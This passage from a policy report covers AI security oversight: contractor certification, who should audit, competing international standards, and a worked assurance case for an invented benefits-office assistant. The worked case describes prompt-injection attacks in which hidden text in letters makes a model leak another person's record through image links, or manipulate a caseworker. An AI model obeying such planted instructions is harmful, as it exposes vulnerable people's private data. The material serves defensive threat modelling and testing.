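A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report on their own security, including who can access the model's parameters and how people have evaded its safeguards. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate, and report serious incidents such as stolen parameters within 72 hours. This would keep the record much more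 current than an audit every three years. Given MORSECORP's score, someone should probably also check a few of the certifications.

### Which assessor finds more faults?

A direct comparison would make it easier to settle the argument over who should assess AI security. Researchers could prepare a set of summarisers and face matchers with known weaknesses, some planted and some natural, and include a few sound systems. They would assign the systems at random to suppliers' own teams, private auditors, accredited bodies and government testers, give each group the same time and access, and count the faults found and the false alarms. The TrojAI programme tested backdoor detectors in much this way, but nobody seems to have compared types of AI security assessor like this.

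A field experiment on pollution offers more relevant evidence on who should assess AI security than any study in computing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is simpler than attacking a model. Still, it suggests that who pays the auditor and who rechecks the results may matter as much as whether the auditor is private.

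The evidence from CMMC supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. MORSECORP is a single case, and it became public because it went badly wrong. In a 2026 survey of 302 defence contractors, the average self-reported score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy had fallen from 89 to 65 per cent (MeriTalk, 2026). Companies may have become more honest about their doubts as outside audits approached. However, CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, sponsored the survey (Washington Technology, *CMMC's paradox*, 2026). A survey of confidence also cannot show which scores were wrong.

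The Pentagon could get better evidence fairly cheaply. It holds contractors' self-reported scores, and about 2,000 of those companies have since had a private assessment. Comparing each company's last self-reported score with what the assessor found before the company fixed anything would show how much companies overstate their security. During the pause, the department could also pick companies at random for some of its government-led assessments, including some that private assessors have already certified. If government inspectors regularly found faults that the private assessors had missed, Congress would have a reason to pay for more inspectors before extending the scheme to AI.

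## One international standard or several national ones

A supplier that sells its face matcher in five countries may have to pay for five assessments under five sets of rules. An international standard could make most of those assessments unnecessary if each government accepted the others' results. So far, governments have mostly written their own documents first and then taken some to international committees.

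### How a government document becomes a standard

The best precedent for a single international standard comes from ordinary computer security. In the 1990s a few North American and European governments merged their separate criteria for evaluating product security into the Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC then adopted as ISO/IEC 15408. More than 30 countries now accept each other's Common Criteria certificates for products such as firewalls, though generally only up to a fairly low level of scrutiny.

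For AI, Britain chose a regional body, ETSI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) stated that the code would help create a global standard there, and EN 304 223 followed within the year.

In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. The proposal builds on Singapore's own tools, including its AI Verify Toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. If other countries keep most of the method, companies that already use those tools will have a head start, which is one reason for governments to take part in international standard-setting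 even though it is slow.

Regional bodies also adopt international documents. In December 2023, CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO and IEC's 2021 overview of robustness methods as a European document (CEN-CENELEC, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023*, 2023). If nobody merges documents on the same subject, they remain competing options. For example, a purchasing department in Brazil that wants a standard on attacks against AI could now cite either ETSI's EN 304 223 or the newer ISO/IEC 27090.

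### Two committees and one vote per country

ISO and IEC develop their information technology standards in a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 covers AI, and SC 27 covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy. The members are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft the standards. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including some from the United States and China, were due to attend SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026.

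Each country has one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If the only votes come from 36 full members, ten of them can block a draft. The drafters therefore have a strong reason to soften anything a sizeable minority dislikes.

ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, but ISO/IEC 27090 took about four. SC 27 began work in 2022, and the vote on the committee's first full draft closed in March 2024. The vote on the draft international standard closed in July 2025. ISO registered the final draft in March 2026 and published the standard on 14 October (ISO, 2026). A technical specification goes through fewer stages. National bodies had eight weeks in summer 2025 to vote on the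 final draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, and the specification was published that November.

### What the main standards do

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats specific to AI systems | Published October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks: overview | Published March 2021 |
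| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness: formal methods | Published summer 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness: statistical methods | Draft, national vote closed |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing AI: overview | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Testing AI: verification and validation | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Testing AI: red teaming | Project registered April 2025 |
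| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing AI: systems that generate text from prompts | Working group's draft |

Organisations can get a certificate only for ISO/IEC 42001. Its requirements cover areas such as AI policy, risk assessment and internal audit.

ISO/IEC 27090 is the closest match to adversarial machine learning, but it is guidance, so suppliers cannot be certified against it. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's guide, lists at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on the attack, the damage it can do, and how to detect and limit it, which is enough to brief a manager but not to plan a test. IsecT also points out that the standard largely ignores insiders and leaves out AI systems that attack other AI systems. The second omission looks more serious after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

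The 24029 series is about measurement. Part 1 surveys the methods, and part 2 explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a classifier's output. The introduction to part 2 distinguishes proving that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions from showing it statistically. Part 3, on statistical methods, has been in progress since August 2023.

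"Varying conditions" need not involve an attacker. A face matcher can work well in poor light, at odd angles and on cheap cameras, and still accept an impostor wearing a wig.

The 42119 series covers testing more widely. Part 2 adapts existing software-testing standards to AI and starts from the risks of the particular system. ISO sent the first final draft of part 3 back to the committee in October 2025 and registered a second in February 2026. Part 7 would give guidance on planning, running and reporting red-team exercises for every type of AI system, so it is the most relevant part for the face matcher. Part 8, Singapore's proposal, covers only text-to-text systems and would suit the benefits office's summariser. It includes requirements as well as guidance.

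### China, Singapore, Australia and Japan

China has both a broad framework and a detailed standard, and both come from TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity. TC260 is the country's most influential AI standards body, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. It released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, and Sheehan and Singer see growing concern in it about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new version has five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". The level depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The framework also covers job losses and energy use, so attacks on models are a small part of it.

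The standard is much more specific. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to services for the public. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Among other things, providers have to:

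- reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy";
- inspect the model regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find;
- make sure that at least 90 per cent of sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks;
- refuse obviously extreme questions, and answer all the others.

The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but its drafters meant it to support official registration of AI services, so providers have good reason to follow it. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are unsure how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete hard and replace their models quickly. Compliance with the requirement on backdoors is also hard to verify, because no known inspection can rule them out.

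Singapore relies on advice, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) contain no compulsory controls. The guidelines cover five stages of an AI system's life, from planning to disposal. The agency recommends assessing risks more often than for conventional software, and suggests that organisations log the inputs to their AI systems themselves because an outside provider may not do so for privacy reasons. A companion guide collects practical measures. In June 2026 the agency added a supplement on agents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), which explains how to map an agent's workflow and find the points where an attacker could get in. Its worked examples include coding assistants and fraud detection.

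Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for the assurance of AI in government in June 2024. It applies Australia's AI ethics principles to public agencies and covers security, fairness and accountability, among other subjects. For guidance on attacks, agencies can turn to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which carries a set of guidelines that British and American agencies led the work on that year. The centre has also published advice on using AI securely, written with agencies in Norway, Singapore, Sweden and elsewhere.

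Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red teaming in September 2024. It explains how to plan and carry out attacks on systems built on language models. The guide is voluntary, like Singapore's guidelines.

### Would one standard be better?

Suppliers have the most obvious reason to want a single standard. A large company can afford several assessments, but a start-up may stay out of a market that requires another one. Small countries would gain too, because few of them have enough people who are good at attacking language models, and a joint committee would let them draw on other countries' experts.

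Countries already share some of that expertise without a formal standard. Singapore's guidelines refer readers to NIST's taxonomy and to ATLAS, and the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists Singapore's guidelines among its references. The shared-expertise argument for a single standard is therefore weaker than the cost argument, because joint guidance can spread knowledge but no supplier can use it to avoid a second assessment.

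Separate documents are quicker to produce than a single international one. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, and the standard was published nearly four years later. *AI security standard 27090*, a post on the same site as IsecT's guide, attributes ISO's slow processes to the effort needed to align everyone involved. Singapore published its agent supplement less than eight months after opening public consultation. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Singapore's text is voluntary and didn't need a vote. ETSI is a better comparison, and it turned the British code into EN 304 223 in less than a year.

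Governments also have secrets to protect. An intelligence agency that knows of an unpublished way to fool face matchers will not explain it to a committee where rival governments vote. This is a good reason for extra, classified tests of military and border systems, but a poor one for neighbouring countries to set different public standards for their benefits offices.

Different laws are a harder obstacle. China's list of risks reflects Chinese rules on what people may publish, and a vote in SC 42 is unlikely to make Europeans adopt it or China drop it. Vocabulary is also an obstacle, because the Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". GB/T 45654 uses "security" in its own English title, but its American translators chose "safety" because most of the text is about preventing accidents and other unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks.

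### One requirement in three texts

The arguments are easier to weigh against a single requirement, such as testing a system with attacks before anyone uses it.

| | EN 304 223 (Europe) | Guidelines on Securing AI Systems (Singapore) | GB/T 45654 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | Test before release and again before deployment, as part of a security assessment | Carry out "appropriate and effective" security checks and evaluation before release | Check a sample of the model's outputs, and inspect it regularly for backdoors |
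| Status | Requirement for anyone who claims to conform | Good practice | Requirement for anyone who claims to conform |
| Pass mark | None | None | At least 90 per cent of sampled outputs free of the listed risks |

China's standard also mentions a bank of test questions that can provoke risky answers, as one measure providers may use in training and after updates.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers claimants' questions and can update their records. It hires testers who try to hijack the chatbot 1,000 times and succeed 20 times, an attack success rate of 2 per cent. Their report would be good evidence for the European requirement and probably for Singapore's recommendation. It would not show whether the chatbot met China's 90 per cent threshold, which applies to the content of outputs and not to the share of attacks that fail. A European buyer would likewise learn little about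 hijacking from a Chinese test in which 97 per cent of sampled outputs were acceptable, since a chatbot can obey a planted instruction to change a claimant's bank details without writing anything forbidden.

A common test method would immediately help the European and Singaporean buyers. Both texts leave open which attacks to try, how many attempts to allow and what to report. An international standard could specify all three without changing any country's rules on content. Countries disagree widely about which opinions a chatbot may express, but almost all agree that it should not let a stranger redirect someone's benefits. Parts 7 and 8 of the 42119 series could provide roughly such a standard, if national bodies do not weaken them in the voting. Each government could then set its own limit on the attack success rate.

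### What mappings leave unmatched

Where documents differ, officials sometimes publish a mapping that matches each item in one to the nearest item in the other. In 2023 NIST and Singapore published a mapping between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify. NCSC Ireland's *Secure AI Adoption* (2026) comes with a mapping between its AI guidelines for public bodies and CyFun, a general cybersecurity framework. An Irish department that already uses CyFun can see where the AI guidelines fit into its existing work. But the mapping does not connect the guidelines to another country's AI standard, and passing a CyFun assessment does not mean a department has tested a model.

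A mapping can also hide differences between two texts. The joint guidelines of 2023 and Singapore's guidelines of 2024 have almost the same sentence about releasing a system only after security evaluation, and anyone mapping one to the other would mark it as a match. But the 2023 version, which ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* quotes, gives benchmarking and red teaming as examples and adds that developers should be clear with users about known limitations. Because Singapore's sentence leaves out both the examples and the point about limitations, a supplier that had only scanned its software for known flaws could argue that it had followed that sentence, but would find it much harder to argue that it had followed the 2023 version. A useful mapping would list what each text recommends that the other does not.

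Mutual recognition goes further than mapping, because each country agrees to accept the other's assessment results. The Common Criteria countries can do this because their laboratories use the same criteria and methods. AI security assessors do not yet have shared criteria and methods, except for auditing management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

A joint group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI (SC 42) and ISO's committee on conformity assessment has drafted ISO/IEC 42007, a high-level framework for designing assessment schemes for AI systems. The German standards body took comments on the draft until 3 November 2026. If two countries build their schemes on it, each will find it easier to trust how the other chooses and supervises assessors. They would still have to agree on which attacks to test. Otherwise, a face matcher tested only against wigs in one country could enter the other with a certificate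 that officials there took to cover masks.

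## A worked assurance case for one government system

An official who has to approve an AI system may get a list of controls from one team, a test report from another and a certificate from the supplier, and still not know whether the system is safe to run. An assurance case connects such documents. Its writers make a claim about the system, gather evidence, and explain in an argument why the evidence supports the claim.

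The method comes from safety engineering. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces it to the "structured safety case" of the 1970s, in which engineers had to explain how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe. Since the 1990s, engineers have usually drawn the argument as a tree in which the top claim rests on smaller claims and the smallest claims rest on evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) applies the same structure to security, with test results, monitoring reports and code reviews as typical evidence.

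The people who write the case usually want the system approved. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), writers tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and this has contributed to severe accidents. The usual remedy is to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim may be false or its evidence too weak. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a "countercase", which is a complete assurance case for the opposite of the top claim and is best written by a hostile reviewer.

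Researchers have begun to write such cases for AI. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a developer claims that safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse below a set level. Red-teamers try to get forbidden help, and the developer plots how many harmful requests each red-teamer fulfils against the time spent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of case, one in which developers argue that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm and another in which they rely on a red team's attempts to break the safeguards.

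### An invented assistant and its real relatives

Suppose the benefits office replaces its summariser with an assistant that reads each letter, looks up the case record and drafts a reply, which a caseworker checks and sends. The office has 40 caseworkers and receives 600 letters a day. The office, the assistant and all the figures about them are invented.

British departments already have systems that do parts of this job. The Department for Work & Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* reads about 25,000 letters and other documents from citizens a day, but it only labels them. Software removes personal data first, and the system has no internet connection. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* uses briefing documents that contain nothing sensitive to draft replies to outside queries. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* uses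 sensitive case records, but its input comes from the service's own case system, not incoming letters. The invented assistant is riskier than any of these because it combines a stranger's text, private records and an outgoing reply.

None of the three published records mentions prompt injection. They are short public summaries, so the departments may have tested for it without reporting it. The Crown Prosecution Service did have an outside supplier check its tool's security in January 2025. But the Department for Education lists only two risks, over-reliance on the tool and invented facts, and the Department for Work and Pensions reports that it found no key risk at any stage.

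### The boundary and the threat model

The office first decides what the official is being asked to approve. It draws the boundary around the software that receives letters, the model (run in the office's own cloud account), the program that looks up records, and the screen on which caseworkers see drafts. The case database and the mailing system are outside the boundary and have their own authorisations. DoD advises organisations to evaluate every connection across the boundary, citing control CA-3, "Information Exchange". The assistant has three such connections, which carry letters in, records in, and approved drafts out.

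The case records need the most protection, followed by the accuracy of the replies. Availability matters less, because caseworkers can write their own letters for a few days if the assistant fails.

The threat model has four lines, like the earlier one for the face matcher:

- The system reads a letter and one or more case records, and drafts a reply for a caseworker to send.
- The attacker wants to see somebody else's record, for example a former partner's.
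- The attacker knows the design, the code and the instructions that the office gave the model, but no passwords.
- The attacker can send any number of letters in any name, but cannot log in and has no accomplice in the office.

The third line is deliberately harsh. Few people who write to a benefits office will have seen its code, but one of them might be a former contractor who has.

The office has to stop attacks like these two. In the first, a claimant sends a letter with a hidden line that tells the assistant to open a neighbour's record and copy it into the reply. In NIST's taxonomy, this is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) that compromises connected resources (NISTAML.039). The ATLAS techniques are AML.T0051.001 for the injection, AML.T0068 for hiding it, and AML.T0085.001 for using the agent's tools to collect data.

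In the other attack, which needs no second record, the attacker writes in the victim's name and quotes her claim number, so the assistant opens her record as it should. The attacker also uses hidden text to instruct the model to put her details into the web address of an image. The details reach the attacker's server when the caseworker's screen loads the image, before anyone has approved the draft. MITRE lists this method as "LLM Response Rendering" (AML.T0077). Vassilev and colleagues mention image loading under NISTAML.036 (leaks from user interactions), but here the data come from a restricted record, so NISTAML.039 fits better.

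Both attacks are plausible. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists a June 2025 exercise in which researchers from Zenity showed how an attacker could extract an organisation's data through an AI customer-service agent.

### A top claim that the evidence can support

The office would like to claim that its assistant resists prompt injection, but could not support the claim. *SecPO* (2026) describes a new way to train models to resist such attacks. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3 per cent of the time on the resulting model, compared with 94.0 per cent on an earlier hardened model. Despite this large improvement, an attacker would need only about eight letters on average if each had an independent 13.3 per cent chance of working.

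The office therefore makes a claim that does not depend on how well the model resists: even if a letter takes complete control of the model, the assistant cannot disclose one person's record to another member of the public. The claim rests on four smaller ones:

1. While working on a letter, the model can read only one person's record.
2. Nothing the model writes can leave the system except in a draft that a caseworker has approved.
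3. The approved draft can go only to the address on that same record.
4. The model keeps nothing from one letter to the next.

If these four claims are true and there is no other way out, the top claim must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby call this step deductive, and prefer it to one where the smaller claims only make the top claim likely. They would also ask for evidence that the list of routes is complete, so the office adds "there is no other way out" as a fifth claim, which is the hardest to support.

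The argument holds even if the model does whatever the attacker wants, so it also covers a backdoor that a letter might trigger. The office therefore does not have to show that the model has no backdoor, which nobody could do.

### Five controls

| Control | Catalogue entry or provision | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software opens one record, using a claim number that a clerk has typed in; the model cannot ask for another | EN 304 223, provision 5.1.2-6; SP 800-53, AC-06 | Claim 1 |
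| The model has no internet access and starts afresh for each letter, and its drafts appear as plain text | SP 800-53, SC-07 (boundary protection) | Claims 2 and 4 |
| The mailing system takes the address from the record and ignores any address in the draft | SP 800-53, AC-04 (information flow enforcement) | Claim 3 |
| A caseworker compares each draft with the letter and the record before approving it | EN 304 223, provision 5.1.4-3 | Accuracy of replies |
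| The system logs every record opened, draft written and approval given, and staff review the logs weekly | EN 304 223, provision 5.4.2-1; SP 800-53, SI-04 | Detection of failures in the other four |

Published advice on the first control conflicts. In a mitigation that PromptRiskDB reproduces, MITRE suggests that an agent's tools can inherit the user's access rights. That would give the tools far too much access here, because a caseworker can open every record in the office. The NCSC's David C recommends giving the model only the privileges of the person whose text it is reading, which suits this system much better.

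ETSI also requires operators to check and clean inputs (provision 5.2.1-4.1). The office does this by turning each letter into an image and reading only the text a person could see. This removes instructions hidden in white type but not an instruction in ordinary type on page nine of a long letter, so the argument for the top claim does not rely on this step.

### Tests that can block release

EN 304 223 does not specify a number of attempts, a test length or a pass mark, so the office has to choose its own. It writes them down before testing starts because it would be tempted to relax them afterwards.

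| Test | Who attacks, and with what access | Size | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Two outside testers with the source code, who replace the model with a program they control | 5 days, 200 attempts covering every connection | One disclosure |
| Live attack | Three outside testers with all the documents and the model's instructions | 10 days, 300 letters aimed at disclosure and 300 at false replies | One disclosure, or more than 30 false drafts |
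| Caseworkers' checks | 20 caseworkers, who know about the trial but not which drafts are false | Half a day, 600 drafts of which 60 are false | Caseworkers approve more than 3 false drafts |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* supports two of these choices. It recommends giving a red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the red team. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not miss the same thing.

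The containment test is unusual in that the testers replace the model with their own program, which does everything a hijacked model might try. It requests other records, writes image links, changes the address and leaves notes for the next letter. The live testers also try to get records out, but they can miss a flaw in the surrounding software if the model refuses most planted instructions.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

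(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

where *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence. It is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for weak evidence. Let *c* be "there is no way out" and *e* be "the testers got no record out". If the claim is true, the testers are certain to fail, so P(*e* | *c*) is 1. Suppose there is in fact a hole, and the live testers would miss it 60 per cent of the time because the model keeps refusing them. Their failure then scores (1 − 0.6)/(1 + 0.6), or 0.25. Testers who control the model directly might miss the hole only 10 per cent of the time, and their failure scores about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements, and these ones are guesses. They do show why the office should not economise on the cheaper test.

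The live attack is still necessary because containment does not prevent false replies. A letter could make the model write that the office has approved a claim when it has not, and only a caseworker could stop that reply. Under provision 5.1.4-3, an organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk has to verify the technical measures that support that oversight. The caseworkers' trial is one way to do that. If they approve 3 of the 60 false drafts, they have missed 5 per cent, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent.

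### A reviewer who argues the opposite

The office then hires a reviewer, who had no part in building or testing the assistant, to write the countercase that a letter *can* disclose another person's record. She records each objection on a form like the one in *Defeater Cards* (2026), with the claim it affects, a description of the problem and its source. Recording the source helps readers distinguish observed problems from imagined ones.

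Her first card, the most serious, describes an imagined attack. She noticed from the database layout that records contain information about other people. A man's record may include the new address of a former partner who left because he was violent. He writes a letter telling the model to list every address it can find. The model reads one record, a caseworker approves the draft, and the reply goes to the man's own address. The assistant has told him where she lives, yet Claims 1 to 4 are all literally true if "one person's record" means one file.

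The office changes the lookup program so that it returns only twelve fields, none about anyone else. It rewrites claim 1 to match, and the testers repeat the containment test. The official could now trust the case more, because somebody searched hard and the office fixed what she found, or less, because the designers had missed something so important. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that experts disagree about how a resolved defeater affects confidence. An official might reasonably ask for a few more days of review before deciding.

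Another card describes an attack that the office cannot fully stop. The hijacked model adds a line to the draft, "Before sending, paste in the payment history from claim 5512", and a tired caseworker does it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack under NISTAML.036, in which researchers planted instructions that made a model persuade its user to reveal a piece of information. The caseworker has the right to open claim 5512, so limiting the model's permissions will not help. The office can train its staff and search the logs for such cases.

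The reviewer also points out that an impostor who has already persuaded the office to change the victim's address will receive the replies meant for her. This fraud works just as well without AI, so it belongs in the mailing and records systems' own files.

### What the official accepts

An organisation can accept its residual risk or, as Kressel and colleagues point out, deal with it another way, such as through insurance. A vague entry such as "some risk of prompt injection remains" gives an official little basis for a decision, so the office tries to quantify the false replies.

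The office receives about 150,000 letters a year. If one in a thousand contains a planted instruction, that is 150 letters. If the live testers got a false draft from 10 per cent of their letters, which is just within the limit, the office should expect about 15 false drafts a year. Caseworkers who miss between 5 and 12 per cent of those would send one or two. The one-in-a-thousand rate is the weakest figure, since nobody publishes how often people plant instructions in letters to governments. If the true rate were one in a hundred, the office would send between 8 and 18 false replies a year.

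The director of the benefits service, not the head of IT security, should sign. A false reply is a failure of the service as well as a breach of security, and the DoD guide shows how easily two officials can each leave responsibility for a model's performance to the other. The director can also choose to accept only part of the risk, for example by letting the assistant draft answers to general enquiries but keeping letters about payments or domestic violence for caseworkers alone.

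### Events that void the file

Assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI agents undermine this assumption because their models, prompts and tools keep changing. It recommends that the argument for an agent should track "invalidation events". The structure of the case helps here, because the office can see which claims each event affects:

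- A new model version voids the live attack and the caseworkers' trial, but not the containment test, which never used the model. ETSI requires organisations to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (provision 5.2.3-3).
- A new tool or connection voids the top claim. If the assistant gained the ability to send email, an attacker could hide a record in an apparently normal message, which MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists as AML.T0086.
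- A new field in the lookup program voids claim 1 until somebody has checked whose information it contains.
- A shared store of past letters voids claim 4. An instruction planted in one letter could wait there and take effect when the model answers another.
- A higher daily target for caseworkers voids their trial, because they will have less time to read each draft.
- A disclosure, or a published attack that the testers did not try, voids whatever claim it contradicts.

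The office should also review the file every year, even if none of these has happened, as DoD requires for security controls. EN 304 223 covers new settings and model updates, but neither it nor the American guidance treats a busier office as a reason to reassess the system.

A neighbouring office that buys the same assistant should reuse only part of the file. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger in which evidence from one deployment never counts towards another. DoD lets organisations share evidence after a review of whether it meets the needs of the new use. For this assistant, it seems sensible to combine the two approaches. The neighbour could reuse the list of attacks and the testers' program, but would have to run the tests again because it has its own database and caseworkers.

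### Staff, time and gaps in the frameworks

Published figures for this kind of work are hard to find. The closest are probably those for a test of OpenAI's monitoring software that METR reported in October 2026. The test took two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, three weeks, or about 30 working days in total if both worked full time. The estimates below are rough guesses for the invented assistant and don't include building the controls.

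| Step | Working days | Do the US and European frameworks specify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and what to protect | 4 | Yes |
| Threat model | 4 | Partly: they name attacks, but leave the attacker's knowledge open |
| Top claim and argument | 10 | No |
| Choosing and recording controls | 5 | Yes |
| Containment test | 10 | No: they require testing, but not this method |
| Live attack | 30 | Partly: they set no number of attempts and no pass mark |
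| Caseworkers' trial | 15 | Partly: EN 304 223 requires verification, but has no method |
| Countercase | 8 | No |
| Decision on residual risk | 2 | Partly: they say who decides, but not how much risk is acceptable |
| List of voiding events | 2 | Partly: they cover changes to the system, but not to the staff's workload |
| Total | 90 | |

At an assumed $1,200 a day, 90 days would cost $108,000, near the top of the Pentagon's estimates for a CMMC assessment. The final version of prEN 18282 may fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column, since its drafters plan to include acceptance criteria. A standard is unlikely to supply the top claim, because that depends on what each office has to protect.

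Whether 90 days is too much depends on how many letters the assistant handles. The Department for Education expects its tool to cut drafting time from about 30 minutes to one minute for each of about 800 queries a month. If that is right, the department will save roughly 52 working days a month, and an office with similar savings would make up the 90 days spent on the file in less than two months. However, the forecast predates user testing, and one minute leaves a caseworker little time to notice a false sentence.

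Reassessment could take longer than preparing the original file. Repeating the live attack and the caseworkers' trial takes 45 days. The Crown Prosecution Service regularly releases new versions of its tool and may change models when it does. If the benefits office changed its model every quarter, it would spend 180 days a year on those two tests alone. It can avoid much of this by requiring the supplier, in the contract, to give notice before replacing the model, and by changing the model only once a year.

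The work is harder to justify for a small office, because most of it stays the same however few letters the office receives. On the Department for Education's figures, an office that answers 50 letters a month would save about three days a month and would need more than two years to recover the time spent on the first file. It would do better to follow that department's design and give the assistant no access to case records.
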